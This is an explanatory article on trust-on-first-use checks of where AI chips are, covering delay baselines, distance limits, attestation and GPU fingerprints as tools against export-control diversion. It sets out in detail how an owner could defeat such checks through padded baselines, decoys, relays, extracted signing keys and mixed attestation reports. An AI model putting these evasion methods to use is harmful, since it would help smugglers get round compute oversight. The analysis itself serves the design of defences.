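# Trust-on-first-use checks on the location of AI chips

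## What trust on first use means for a chip's location

A trust-on-first-use location check is a way to detect that an AI chip has moved, or that a different device has begun to answer in its place. An AI chip, which engineers also call an accelerator or a GPU, is a processor built to train or run AI models. Nvidia's H200 is one example. Early in the chip's life, a verifier, which may be a regulator, the chip's maker or an auditor, measures the chip and stores the results. The verifier accepts this first record without full proof that it is correct. It then measures the chip again from time to time and treats a departure from the record as suspicious.

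The verifier enrols a chip by recording measurements of it for the first time. These measurements are the chip's baseline, which can include its identity, its location or both. The chip's owner is whoever holds it, and some owners have reason to hide where their chips are.

The name "trust on first use" comes from network security, where it describes a common way of recognising a remote computer.

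### The idea in network security

Secure Shell (SSH) is a protocol for logging in to a remote computer, the server, over an untrusted network. The server holds a secret key and gives out a matching public key. Anyone who knows the public key can check that a reply comes from the holder of the secret key. The difficulty is learning the right public key in the first place. In a man-in-the-middle attack, an attacker on the path between user and server can offer a false key, pose as the server and read everything that passes.

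*The Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol Architecture* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006), the standard that sets out SSH's design, describes two ways for the client, the user's software, to know which key belongs to a server. The client can keep its own list of servers and their keys, or a certification authority, an organisation that clients already trust, can vouch for each key. No such authority had wide coverage of the internet in 2006, so the standard also allows the client to accept a server's key unchecked at the first connection, save it, and compare the server's key with the saved copy at every later connection.

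The client saves the key in a file named known_hosts. If the server later presents a different key, a client with strict checking on shows a warning and refuses to connect, as Oracle's *Working With known_hosts* explains. According to IBM's *Host key checking*, the client also disables password login so that the user cannot give a password to an impostor.

*Opportunistic Security* (Dukhovni, 2014) defines trust on first use as accepting and storing a key for a claimed identity "without authenticating that assertion". Some engineers call this practice a "leap of faith". Later connections are safe from man-in-the-middle attacks if no such attack succeeded during the first one.

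*Perspectives* (Wendlandt, Andersen and Perrig, 2008) describes two weaknesses of the method. A client that accepts any key at first contact has no defence against an attacker who is already there. When a key changes later, somebody has to decide whether the change is innocent, and a user who simply approves the new key gets no protection. Dukhovni similarly notes that routine key replacement can be hard to tell from an attack.

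The designers of SSH knew that accepting a first connection unchecked made that connection less secure. Ylonen and Lonvick advise against doing so by default, but they argue that a secure system brings no benefit if people do not use it, and that SSH is far safer than the older login tools it replaced even when the first connection is unchecked. The case for trust on first use has always depended on what it is compared with, which for AI chips is mostly no location check at all.

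### Why anyone checks where a chip is

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China and other destinations. These controls govern sales but do not verify where chips end up (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, *5G CATS*, 2026). They assume that authorities can confirm the end user after a sale and detect diversion through third countries, but they provide no means of doing either (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

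Rival states that agreed to limit AI development would also want evidence that the other side was keeping its word. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* sketches a verification system for such an agreement. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that location checks would give honest owners a cheap way to show that they still have their chips.

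Satellite positioning is a poor way to check a chip's location. GPS signals often fail to get through data centre walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, and an owner can counterfeit them. Brass and Aarne's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2024) cites a demonstration of such counterfeiting that cost about $200. Most proposals therefore rely on timing.

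### Landmarks, delays, attestation and fingerprints

A landmark is a server at a known place that exchanges timed messages with the chip. The round-trip time is the interval between sending a message and receiving the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a fast reply limits how far away the chip can be. IAPS gives the example of a chip in Tokyo and a landmark in Osaka. Half the round-trip time is 4.665 milliseconds, so the chip can be at most 933 kilometres from Osaka, which makes a location in China implausible.

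A slow reply is much less informative. Internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, and the owner can add delay on purpose, which is known as padding. On one route IAPS traced from Moscow to New York, data travelled 11,050 kilometres to cover a distance of about 7,500.

Timing alone does not show which device sent the reply, so a verifier can also use attestation, in which a device proves its identity and state by signing a statement with a key held inside it. Modern GPUs can do this, the researcher Erich Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. But if an owner could extract the key and load it onto a second chip, O'Gara and colleagues note, the second chip could stay at the approved site and reply as if it were the first.

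A hardware fingerprint is a possible answer to that problem. It is a measurable pattern, caused by small manufacturing differences, that tells one chip from another of the same model. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) obtain one by making a GPU's many processing units race to increase a shared counter. The order in which the units reach the counter varies from chip to chip. A number called a seed sets up each race, and a new seed produces a new pattern, so an owner cannot simply record one answer and send it again.

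### The check, step by step

No single published system defines the procedure, but the proposals have enough in common to describe it in five steps.

1. The verifier enrols the chip. To record identity, it notes the chip's public key or runs the fingerprint test with a range of seeds. To record location, several landmarks exchange messages with the chip, many times over, because any one delay may be unusual.

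2. The verifier stores the results as the baseline. They could sit in a chip registry, a list of chips with their owners and declared locations. It is worth keeping the two kinds of entry apart, since the declared location is the owner's claim and the baseline is the verifier's own measurement.

3. The verifier measures the chip again. In the design by Rajaraman and colleagues, which times messages over a 5G radio link, the requests arrive at random moments so that the owner cannot predict them. Each exchange also carries a number that is never reused, which makes old replies worthless.

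4. The verifier compares the new measurements with the old. A key either matches or does not. Fingerprints and delays vary a little even when nothing has happened, and the verifier has to choose a tolerance. Rajaraman and colleagues set theirs so that about one honest reply in a thousand arrives too late. A stricter limit would accuse more honest owners, and a looser one would leave more room to hide a move.

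5. The verifier responds to a mismatch. It may open an enquiry, slow the chip's connections to other chips or disable the chip until the owner explains, all of which IAPS lists as options. If the explanation is acceptable, the verifier replaces the old baseline with a new one, which is re-enrolment.

False alarms are certain to occur, so the response to a failed check matters. An earlier design, PowerCATS, overwrites a chip's key after a failed check, so the chip can no longer start up. Rajaraman and colleagues instead use short permissions to compute, which they call execution leases. A chip that misses a check stops working when its current lease runs out and resumes after the next check it passes. Only a chip with nine or more misses in its last 1,000 checks is considered for further action. Their system compares replies with a limit set for the whole site, not with each chip's own history,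 but a check against a chip's own baseline would also need to tolerate occasional misses.

### Is it the same chip, and has it moved?

A verifier can use a baseline to check whether the same chip is answering and whether that chip has moved. The first check uses keys and fingerprints, and the second uses delays.

Neither the identity check nor the delay measurement is much use alone. A chip with the right key could be anywhere, and an unchanged delay could come from any machine left behind at the old address. Tee and Happel describe this decoy problem as the reason for tying identity to timing. Using both also helps the verifier interpret an alarm. If the key still matches but the delay has jumped, the chip may have moved, or a network operator may have changed a route. If the delay is steady but the fingerprint no longer matches, another chip may have been substituted, or the fingerprint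 may have drifted with temperature or age.

In IAPS's 2024 paper, Brass and Aarne suggest using a chip's own delay history, an idea they credit to Lennart Heim, a researcher in AI governance. If a chip's established delay to a landmark suddenly grows or shrinks, somebody may have moved the chip, possibly in secret. Brass and Aarne also name innocent causes, such as a change in the data centre's connections or in the wider internet, so they treat the signal as a reason to investigate and not as proof. They do not call this trust on first use, and they do not develop the idea. It is one item in a list of uses, and their worked examples rely on maximum distances instead.

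Trust on first use has an advantage over the maximum-distance method in parts of the world where delay is a poor guide to distance. IAPS reports an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai and about 349 between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times further away. A verifier could learn very little about distance from those figures, but could still use them to check whether a chip's delay had changed since last month, as long as the route was reasonably stable.

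### Three kinds of enrolment

How much a baseline is worth depends on who was in control of the chip when the verifier made it.

With factory enrolment, the maker records the chip's identity before sale. Tee and Happel propose this for fingerprints, and IAPS proposes placing a unique secret key in each chip. The future owner has had no chance to interfere, so there is good reason to trust the identity record from the start. The maker's role is like that of the authority that certifies a key in SSH. But factory enrolment cannot supply a baseline for location, because delays measured at a factory give no information about the data centre where the chip will run.

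With inspected enrolment, someone the verifier trusts is at the site during the first measurements, so there is also a witness to the location. This costs more, and it works only if the inspector makes sure that the equipment in the room is what responds to the measurements. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports an allegation that exporters used dummy equipment to pass audits, which suggests that counting boxes would not be enough.

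With unattended enrolment, the chip contacts the landmarks from wherever the owner has installed it, and the verifier accepts the resulting measurements. The worked examples from IAPS begin this way, with a chip that connects "upon deployment". Only unattended enrolment is strictly trust on first use, because the verifier stores a claim that nobody has checked.

Real schemes are likely to mix the three. A maker could certify the chip's key at the factory but leave the location baseline to the first connection, so nobody would vouch for the location. Rajaraman and colleagues try to close that gap by linking each chip to a mobile subscription and checking the chip's reported radio cell against the records of the licensed carrier that runs the cell. They have specified this check but not yet simulated it.

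### Where the comparison with SSH fails

In SSH, the client and the server both want the client to recognise the server correctly. The threat model of Wendlandt and colleagues requires both to be trustworthy, though an attacker may control any path through the network. To corrupt the first contact, an attacker must be able to intercept the connection at the time it is made, and for most connections no attacker is in that position.

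Rajaraman and colleagues assume an adversary who owns the chip and controls its software, network, power supply and surroundings. This owner also decides when and where an unattended chip first connects, so they don't need luck to interfere with that connection. The party being measured may therefore be the adversary from the first message, and a false first record is the most obvious thing for a smuggler to try.

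In another IAPS example, a Japanese company buys a chip and resells it to a restricted Chinese firm, which installs it in Shanghai before the chip has contacted any landmark. Its messages take 24.24 milliseconds to reach Osaka. If the verifier only stored that delay and watched for changes, the chip could run in Shanghai for years without raising an alarm. But with that delay, the chip could be up to 4,848 kilometres from Osaka, so a verifier who also applied a distance limit at enrolment could not rule out China and would have grounds to investigate at once.

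Wendlandt and colleagues' remedy for SSH only partly carries over to chip location. They had independent servers, called notaries, record each SSH server's key from many points on the network, reasoning that an attacker could rarely control every path for long. Landmarks also measure from many points, but every path to a chip ends at equipment that its owner controls. The owner can therefore delay all the replies by the same amount, but cannot make them travel faster than light.

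## What an early baseline can prove, and under which assumptions

### The comparison test

At enrolment the verifier stores one delay for each landmark. Call the stored delay to landmark i bᵢ. At a later check the verifier times the same landmark again and gets rᵢ. It raises an alarm if the two differ, in either direction, by more than a tolerance tᵢ:

|rᵢ − bᵢ| > tᵢ

Suppose the baseline for one landmark is 20 milliseconds and the tolerance is 2. Replies that take between 18 and 22 milliseconds pass, and a reply that takes 25 raises an alarm. Network queues can only lengthen a round trip, so it makes sense to take the fastest of many measurements on each occasion. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) uses the fastest round trip in this way to locate rented GPUs.

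One landmark is not enough, because many places are equally far from it. If a chip moves 1,000 kilometres, from 500 kilometres east of a landmark to 500 kilometres west of it, its delay may not change. Each additional landmark rules out more of these places.

The Landmarks' positions also matter. If they surround the site, any move takes the chip further from at least one of them, and the delay to that landmark should grow. If they all lie on one side, the owner can move the chip towards them, which shortens every path, and then add padding until the delays match the old ones. *Secure Positioning in Wireless Networks* (Čapkun and Hubaux, 2006) proposes verifiable multilateration, which uses the same geometry to protect wireless devices against false positions and distances. A device inside a triangle of measuring stations cannot fake another position in the triangle without making at least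 one distance look shorter than it is.

### The speed-of-light limit

The comparison test says nothing about where the chip is. For that the verifier needs a physical limit. In a round trip of R milliseconds, a signal moving at v kilometres per millisecond covers at most v × R kilometres, out and back. The chip is therefore no further from the landmark than half of that:

distance ≤ v × R / 2

In optical fibre, v is about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows 100 kilometres of distance. R also includes the time the chip spends working out its reply, which makes the limit looser but still valid. The verifier can draw a circle with the corresponding radius around each landmark, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

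Alpay and Alpay call round-trip time "one-sided evidence", because the owner can make a reply later but never sooner than the limit allows.

Radio and laser links can carry signals faster than fibre, at close to the speed of light in a vacuum (about 300 kilometres per millisecond), so the fibre figure is not a strict limit. IAPS mentions the option of using the vacuum speed, which no owner could beat, but this makes the radius of each circle about 50% longer. In the example of a chip in Tokyo and a landmark in Osaka, the limit rises from 933 to 1,400 kilometres. Shanghai is about 1,360 kilometres from Osaka, so the same reply would no longer rule out China. After some trials with real delays, IAPS thought that honest owners might be unable to prove their chips' locations in more than half of cases at the vacuum speed. The examples below use the speed in fibre.

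Cryptographers call this kind of check distance bounding. *Security of Distance Bounding Protocols*, in the Encyclopedia of Cryptography and Security, credits the first such protocols to Stefan Brands and David Chaum. They designed them to counter distance fraud, in which a device pretends to be closer to the verifier than it is, and mafia fraud, in which an attacker impersonates a device by relaying its messages. Mafia fraud closely resembles using a relay at an approved data centre to pass the verifier's messages to a smuggled chip. Accurate timing exposes the relay because messages take longer to travel the extra distance.

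Timing is only accurate if the chip computes its reply quickly. Parno points out in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* that the security chips then built into ordinary computers took half a second or more to sign a message. In half a second, light could go round the Earth about four times. GPU fingerprints have the same problem. One run of the test by Tee and Happel takes about 2.9 seconds, and they warn that an owner might find a way to run it faster and use the time saved to hide a move. Saving 1% would free 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel 2,900 kilometres through fibre and back. Distance-bounding protocols usually avoid this by timing a simple exchange, often of single bits, and leaving the slower cryptography outside the timed part.

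### Why a baseline shows change but not location

A round trip consists of travel time, processing time in the equipment along the way, and any padding. If the cable route is L kilometres long, the equipment takes q milliseconds and the owner adds p milliseconds, the baseline is:

b = 2L/v + q + p

Suppose that the chip later has a route of length L′ and padding p′, and that q has not changed. The difference between the new measurement and the baseline is then:

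r − b = 2(L′ − L)/v + (p′ − p)

The equipment time and the length of the original route cancel out, leaving only the changes. A long detour therefore does not affect the result as long as it stays the same.

For the same reason, the comparison does not reveal a chip's location. A chip in Tokyo and a chip in Shanghai can each match their own baselines perfectly. A move can also go unnoticed if the longer route increases the equation's first term and removing old padding reduces the second by the same amount.

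The comparison supports the conclusion "this chip has not moved" only if six assumptions are true. The next six subsections take them in turn.

### Honest enrolment

The classic account of trust at first contact is Stajano and Anderson's *The Resurrecting Duckling*. A newly hatched duckling imprints on the first moving thing that makes a sound, treating it as its mother. Stajano and Anderson propose that a new household or medical device should similarly accept the first party that sends it a secret key as its owner, and obey that owner from then on.

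This works only if the first contact is between the right two parties. Stajano and Anderson give the example of a doctor who takes one thermometer from a bowl of ten and needs to know that the palmtop computer is exchanging a key with that thermometer and not another in the bowl. Their solution is to touch the two devices together and send the key through the electrical connection, which leaves no doubt about which devices are involved.

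With AI chips the roles are reversed, because the verifier has to learn to recognise the device. The closest equivalent to physical contact is an inspector watching the chip in the rack answer the first messages. Unattended enrolment has no such step, so a false first record can pass unnoticed, and every later comparison then relies on it. Rajaraman and colleagues face a similar difficulty with the time limit they set for each site, and they leave open how to calibrate it without interference from the owner.

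The simplest option Parno considers, which he calls the "null" solution, is to ask a computer for its key and trust that no malicious software is present. But many computers, including some new ones, are already infected. Parno assumes that someone trustworthy can vouch for the machine's physical safety, but a verifier who distrusts a chip's owner cannot assume this.

### The same chip answering

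This assumption rules out decoys. Parno describes a related problem, which he calls the cuckoo attack. Malicious software on a user's computer forwards requests meant for the computer's own security chip to a second chip that the attacker holds. The second chip is genuine and has a valid certificate from its manufacturer, so its responses look correct.

Parno writes the situation down as a set of logical rules and shows that they force the user to conclude that the computer is both trustworthy and untrustworthy. The faulty rule is that a security chip is inside a computer whenever the computer reports that it is. To avoid the contradiction, the user has to learn which chip is in which machine from a trusted person or through a direct hardware connection. For AI chips, the maker's records can link a key to a particular chip, but someone still has to establish which building that chip is in.

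Parno adds that cutting the network connection between the two machines is not enough, because the attacker can copy the second chip's key to the first machine. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for more heavily protected AI hardware, stronger physical protection for the key would make location checks much more trustworthy. Alpay and Alpay rely on a fingerprint instead of a key.

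### Stable measurements

The more delays vary when the owner is honest, the wider the tolerance has to be. Each extra millisecond of tolerance lets an owner add about 100 kilometres of fibre without raising an alarm.

Rajaraman and colleagues derive a similar relation for their 5G system, in which the distance an owner can hide depends on the gap between the site's time limit and the fastest honest reply. In their simulation the gap is 2.60 milliseconds, or 260 kilometres. They call this an estimate and not a guarantee, partly because it assumes that the extra travel time adds directly to the measured delay.

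The assumption that a longer path measurably increases the delay fails on an ordinary 5G cell. Replies have to wait for fixed sending slots, so a slightly late reply often goes out in the same slot as an on-time one. In a simulation, 750 kilometres of extra fibre added less than a millisecond to the median delay. A measurement can therefore look steady because part of the path masks the change that the verifier is looking for.

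### An owner unable to reproduce the baseline elsewhere

For a fingerprint, this means that nobody can produce the right answer in time without access to the real chip. Tee and Happel describe this condition as hard to meet. It has to hold even against an owner who knows exactly how the test works and has seen how other GPUs respond to the same seed. Tee and Happel suggest developing many different tests, so that an owner who has learned to imitate one could still fail the next.

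The owner must match the baseline delay to every landmark from the new site. They can add padding where the new delay is too short, but where it is too long they need a faster connection or a baseline that already included spare delay. IAPS points to dark fibre, cable capacity that a customer can lease privately to avoid the congestion and detours of the public internet. It estimates that a line from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad to Gdansk in Poland would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Some of the most likely adversaries probably already have access to such lines.

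### An intact record

Anyone who can edit the baseline can make a relocated chip look normal. *SFPF* (2026), which deals with swapped components in wireless devices, states the necessary assumptions: a trusted party measures each device before deployment, the adversary cannot change the stored fingerprints, and every authorised hardware change requires re-enrolment.

Alpay and Alpay protect their record with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single landmark entry. A verifier can use the hash to detect later edits, but not to tell whether the original measurements were true. The landmarks also need protection, because an attacker who controls one can report any delay they like.

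Re-enrolment is a legitimate way to replace the record, so the verifier must control who can start it. Otherwise an owner could move the chip and enrol it again. Under Stajano and Anderson's policy, an imprinted device accepts a new owner only after it "dies", meaning that it erases the old key. For devices that thieves would want, only the current owner can order this, though a manufacturer might hold a master password in case the owner loses the key. The equivalent rule for an AI chip is that the owner may ask for a new baseline but only the verifier can end the old one.

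### Continued contact

A delay check begins only when somebody installs a chip and connects it to a network. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that the check therefore misses diversion during shipping or storage. If a smuggler takes a chip before its first connection, there is no baseline to compare later measurements against. A chip registry can help by showing which chips should have enrolled by now but have not.

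Contact can also stop later if the owner cuts the power, refuses to run the test or blocks the landmarks. Chips with honest owners also stop responding when they fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where about 0.45% were replaced each year because of hardware and memory failures. At that rate, an operator with 10,000 chips would lose about 45 a year. A verifier could follow up that many cases, and a much higher number would be suspicious.

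The execution leases proposed by Rajaraman and colleagues give the owner a reason to stay in contact. Without hardware of this kind, an owner can stop responding and keep using the chip, at least until someone comes to look for it.

### Two examples of spare delay

An owner who plans a move from the beginning could add 10 milliseconds of padding to every reply during enrolment. The table illustrates this with invented figures for three landmarks, in milliseconds.

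| Landmark | True delay at enrolment | Stored baseline | True delay after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 18 | 15 |
| B | 12 | 22 | 21 |
| C | 20 | 30 | 14 |

After the move, the true delay is still shorter than the stored baseline at every landmark, so the owner can pad the replies back up to the old values and the verifier sees no change. At fibre speed, 10 milliseconds of padding lets the chip move up to 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 kilometres further from each landmark. The owner in the table has used 9 of the 10 milliseconds at landmark B by moving the chip 900 kilometres further from it.

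Spare delay can exist even if the owner is honest at enrolment. Suppose a chip is 800 kilometres from a landmark and its true round trip takes 20 milliseconds. A straight fibre would need only 8 milliseconds, so detours, queues and equipment account for the other 12. A 20-millisecond reply limits the chip only to within 2,000 kilometres of the landmark. If the owner later finds a site with a direct enough link, the chip can move up to 1,200 kilometres farther from the landmark and still reply in 20 milliseconds.

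These examples have the same outer boundary. A later reply passes if it takes no longer than b + t, so a chip that passes can be no further from the landmark than v × (b + t) / 2. The verifier can calculate this boundary without knowing how much of the baseline was padding and how much was a bad route. With a tolerance of 2 milliseconds, the boundary in the honest example grows from 2,000 to 2,200 kilometres.

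### When to accept an enrolment

The remedy follows from that boundary. A verifier should accept an enrolment only if the boundary already excludes the forbidden territory. If the nearest forbidden place is F kilometres from a landmark, the condition is:

v × (b + t) / 2 < F

One landmark that meets the condition is enough if the verifier keeps applying it at every later check. Several landmarks together can also be enough if no forbidden place lies where their circles overlap.

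The rule applies IAPS's proposal for hard time limits, under which a chip that replies too slowly could be in a restricted location. Applying the limit at enrolment removes the benefit of padding the baseline. Padding increases b, so an owner who adds too much fails at enrolment, and one who adds less still cannot move the chip to a restricted location.

The calculation has to include the tolerance. In the Tokyo example, a tolerance of 5 milliseconds would extend the limit from 933 kilometres to 1,433, which would put Shanghai inside the circle. The verifier would need a smaller tolerance or a landmark closer to Tokyo. Near a border, the baseline and tolerance have to be much smaller. Gdansk is only about 100 kilometres from Kaliningrad, so with a landmark in Gdansk they would have to total less than 1 millisecond to rule out Kaliningrad.

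Some honest owners will fail the test because their connections are slow or indirect. The verifier could then install a landmark nearby or send an inspector. IAPS estimates that several dozen landmarks would be enough to cover the world. Regions far from restricted countries would need only a few each, but in East Asia and Eastern Europe each landmark might cover only a major city or its surroundings. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a landmark network would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year.

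The acceptance rule removes the need to trust the owner's account of where the chip is. The check still depends on knowing which device replied, because a decoy in central Tokyo would pass easily.

### What the baseline adds to the limit

A verifier with a good distance limit may not need a baseline. The verifier can apply the same limit at every check and pass any reply that arrives too quickly to have come from forbidden territory. This is simpler than comparing replies with a baseline, and a change of route causes no alarm as long as the reply still arrives in time. If the only goal is to keep chips out of a forbidden country, the limit provides most of the assurance needed.

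With a baseline, the verifier can detect smaller moves than with the limit alone. Suppose the nearest forbidden place is 3,000 kilometres from a landmark and a chip normally replies in 10 milliseconds. The limit alone accepts any reply under 30 milliseconds, so the chip could travel a long way within permitted territory before failing a check. With a baseline and a tolerance of 2 milliseconds, the verifier would get an alarm once the route had grown by more than 200 kilometres. The alarm could reveal, before the chip reached a border, that it had left its registered data centre.

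A baseline also corrects for detours that stay the same, such as those on the slow route between Seoul and Shanghai. But a chip with such a slow connection would fail the acceptance rule, so the verifier should trust its baseline only if somebody witnessed the enrolment. The correction is therefore most valuable where the verifier has to rely on an inspector.

How useful these additions are depends on the owner. IAPS uses three categories of adversary. A minimally adversarial owner spends little on cheating and is very anxious not to be caught. A covertly adversarial owner will spend a lot but still wants to avoid being caught. An openly adversarial owner spends heavily and does not mind being caught.

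The baseline is most useful when nobody planned to move the chip at the time of enrolment, because nobody yet had a reason to falsify the record. For example, an owner may enrol a chip honestly and decide to sell it a year later, or a thief may take it. The person who moves the chip has no padding to remove and can exploit only the spare delay in the original route, which requires a better connection than the one the chip had.

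A covertly adversarial owner who plans ahead can pad every reply with extra delay from the first message, with almost no effort. The acceptance rule still keeps the chip out of forbidden territory, but the owner may be able to hide moves within the permitted area. In the example where the nearest forbidden place is 3,000 kilometres away, the verifier would accept a baseline of up to 28 milliseconds with a tolerance of 2 milliseconds, so the owner could pad a true delay of 10 milliseconds by as much as 18. The owner has to keep up the padding without a mistake, because a single reply that arrives well before the baseline reveals that the baseline included spare delay, and the verifier can then investigate or insist on a lower one.

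The baseline adds very little against an openly adversarial owner. The distance limit still holds if the chip's identity is secure, but the owner can stop responding to location checks and accept the consequences.

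## Experiments on recognising the same chip again

A distance limit is useful only if the reply comes from the enrolled chip. An owner who has moved the chip can leave a decoy at the approved site to answer in its place, or a relay to forward the verifier's messages to the chip.

Signatures and hardware fingerprints can expose a decoy but not a relay, because a relay uses the signature or fingerprint of the real chip, which is just further away. Rajaraman and colleagues note that, in their own design, only a time limit catches a relay that forwards valid replies unchanged.

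| Check | Decoy at the approved site | Relay to the real chip elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Signature, key still secret | Detects it | Misses it |
| Signature, key copied to the decoy | Misses it | Misses it |
| Fingerprint that nobody can imitate | Detects it | Misses it |
| Time limit alone | Misses it | Detects it if the extra delay is large enough |

### Signing keys and physical access

Recent Nvidia GPUs can sign reports as part of confidential computing, a set of hardware features that hide a customer's data from whoever runs the server. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of these features, describes the process. The GPU derives a pair of keys from measurements of its firmware and a secret fused into its circuits. It signs reports with the private key, and a certificate carries the matching public key. The verifier checks the certificates and their revocation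 status, checks the signature, and compares the firmware measurements with a list of allowed values.

Signatures suit a check that has to run for years. The verifier needs no error tolerance, and it can ask for a signature on a new random number as often as it likes. The signing key depends partly on firmware measurements, so a firmware update would probably change it. This makes the certificate that identifies the device a safer baseline.

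*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that the main security issue for such checks is making sure nobody can extract the key. Tee and Happel suggest that laboratory tools such as focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes could extract the keys, though they present this as a possibility and do not claim that anyone has done it to an H200. But Nvidia explicitly places advanced physical attacks outside the scope of confidential computing, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues report in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026).

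Cheaper attacks exist against the ordinary processors that work alongside GPUs. In 2025 researchers published TEE.fail and Battering RAM, two attacks that need physical access to a server's memory. Sakurai explains in *TEE Anchor* (2026) that some Intel systems hold their signing key in main memory, so an attacker with this access and less than $1,000 of equipment can take the key and forge reports. The TEE.fail researchers also used keys from such processors to run GPU work outside the protected environment while still passing Nvidia's attestation.

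AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that physical attacks are out of scope and that the company plans no mitigation. Intel (2025) also considers them out of scope. That may be reasonable for cloud computing, where customers worry more about the operator's software than about physical tampering. But in a location check, the suspected party owns the building and can take its time opening the server.

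### Attestation borrowed from another machine

An owner does not need to copy a key if they can get a genuine machine to sign for them, as in Parno's cuckoo attack. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a proposal for attesting software on client computers, warns of the same attack. A verifier who checks only the signature and the software measurements will accept the genuine machine's report, because neither shows which machine the verifier is communicating with.

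A baseline blocks the simplest form of this attack because the verifier expects the key of one particular chip, so a report from another genuine chip fails. The verifier is still vulnerable when it combines evidence from several sources. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) argues that, for online services, a valid identity and a valid attestation report are not enough if they belong to different endpoints. A location check combines identity with delay, so it has the same weakness unless the same device supplies both.

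*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) studies a harder version of the attack, involving confidential virtual machines. These are rented computers whose memory the processor encrypts so that the operator's software cannot read it. Their attestation reports show what code is running but not where. A cautious customer might therefore also ask for a report from the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with a certificate from the cloud company. In a "mix-and-match" attack, a dishonest operator runs the virtual machine on their own hardware and forwards the TPM requests to an honest server in the cloud, so the customer receives two genuine reports from different machines.

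The proposed defence, Data Center Execution Assurance, links the reports in four steps:

1. As the server starts, its hardware records measurements of the firmware and the main system software in the TPM.
2. The server creates a signing key that works only while those measurements have the approved values.
3. The virtual machine puts a short code computed from the matching public key into its own attestation report, which the processor's attestation system signs.
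4. The customer checks both reports and confirms that they refer to the same key.

If the operator forwards a TPM report from a server with a different key, the codes do not match. Two servers with the same software can have identical measurements, so the customer relies on the TPM's certificate to identify the machine. Rezabek and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an accepted pair of reports comes from a single physical machine. They also built a prototype on Google Cloud servers with Intel processors.

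One of those assumptions is that the data centre is honest about its hardware. Rezabek and colleagues treat it as a disinterested third party, reasoning that a cloud company would lose more from the damage to its reputation than it could gain from a physical attack. They assume no physical tampering, and their design covers ordinary processors, not GPUs.

Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* (September 2026) responds to this and similar designs. Sakurai objects that a TPM adds weaknesses and takes 300 to 550 milliseconds to produce a report. TEE Anchor instead uses the unique ID built into each processor. The organisation that runs a server signs a certificate for this ID, and the verifier compares the ID in the certificate with the one in the attestation report. Even a report forged with a stolen key fails if the key came from a machine outside the organisation, because the processor maker's certificates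 link each key to its own chip. In tests on rented Google and Microsoft servers, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

Both designs are limited for AI chips because they record who was responsible for a machine at enrolment and do not detect a later move. Rezabek and colleagues assume that somebody clears the sensitive keys when hardware leaves its protected site. Sakurai expects the organisation to revoke its certificate when it sells a machine, and does not consider attackers with physical access to the organisation's own servers. An honest cloud company would probably do what both designs require, but a smuggler who controls the site would leave the certificate in force.

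An outside witness would be more useful against such an owner. Sakurai compares TEE Anchor with the Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations that keeps a shared registry of processor IDs and their physical locations. A majority has to approve each addition, and the evidence can include a member's visit to the machine or a tamper-evident radio tag. Sakurai considers this expensive, and that is a fair objection if a company only wants to vouch for its own servers. But when the verifier distrusts the owner, the enrolment's value comes from the witness.

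The check also has to link the GPU to its server. The system in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) puts Nvidia's signed GPU report inside a report signed by the Intel processor's attestation system, and repeats the process about every 72 minutes. This makes it harder to combine reports from different machines. But the link depends on the Intel signing key, which an owner with physical access may be able to extract.

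### Earlier fingerprints

Hardware fingerprints could avoid the problem of stolen keys. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking, researchers first told computers apart remotely by small errors in their clocks, and later by differences in processors, memory and the way GPUs draw images. *CPU-Auth* (2026), which fingerprints ordinary processors, says that a good fingerprint should be unique, so that no two devices share it, and stable, so that neither time nor deliberate interference changes it.

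A physically unclonable function, or PUF, uses manufacturing differences between chips to tell them apart. The verifier sends an input, called a challenge, and the chip's response depends on those differences. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) explains that "strong" PUFs support a large number of challenges, which makes them suitable for proving identity.

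Before Tee and Happel's work, a design called G-PUF tried to recognise GPUs by running them faster than their rated speed and using the errors that appeared when they multiplied matrices. According to *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (2026), responses from different GPUs differed in about 56% of their bits, while repeated responses from the same GPU differed in about 10%. The gap was wide enough to tell the GPUs apart, but the repeated responses were far from identical.

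### Tee and Happel's race between threads

Tee and Happel's test builds on a counter race that Hohentanner and colleagues published in 2025. In the race, parallel strands of a program, called threads, each read a number from a counter, and that number shows the thread's place in the order. The test does not require overclocking or any change to the chip.

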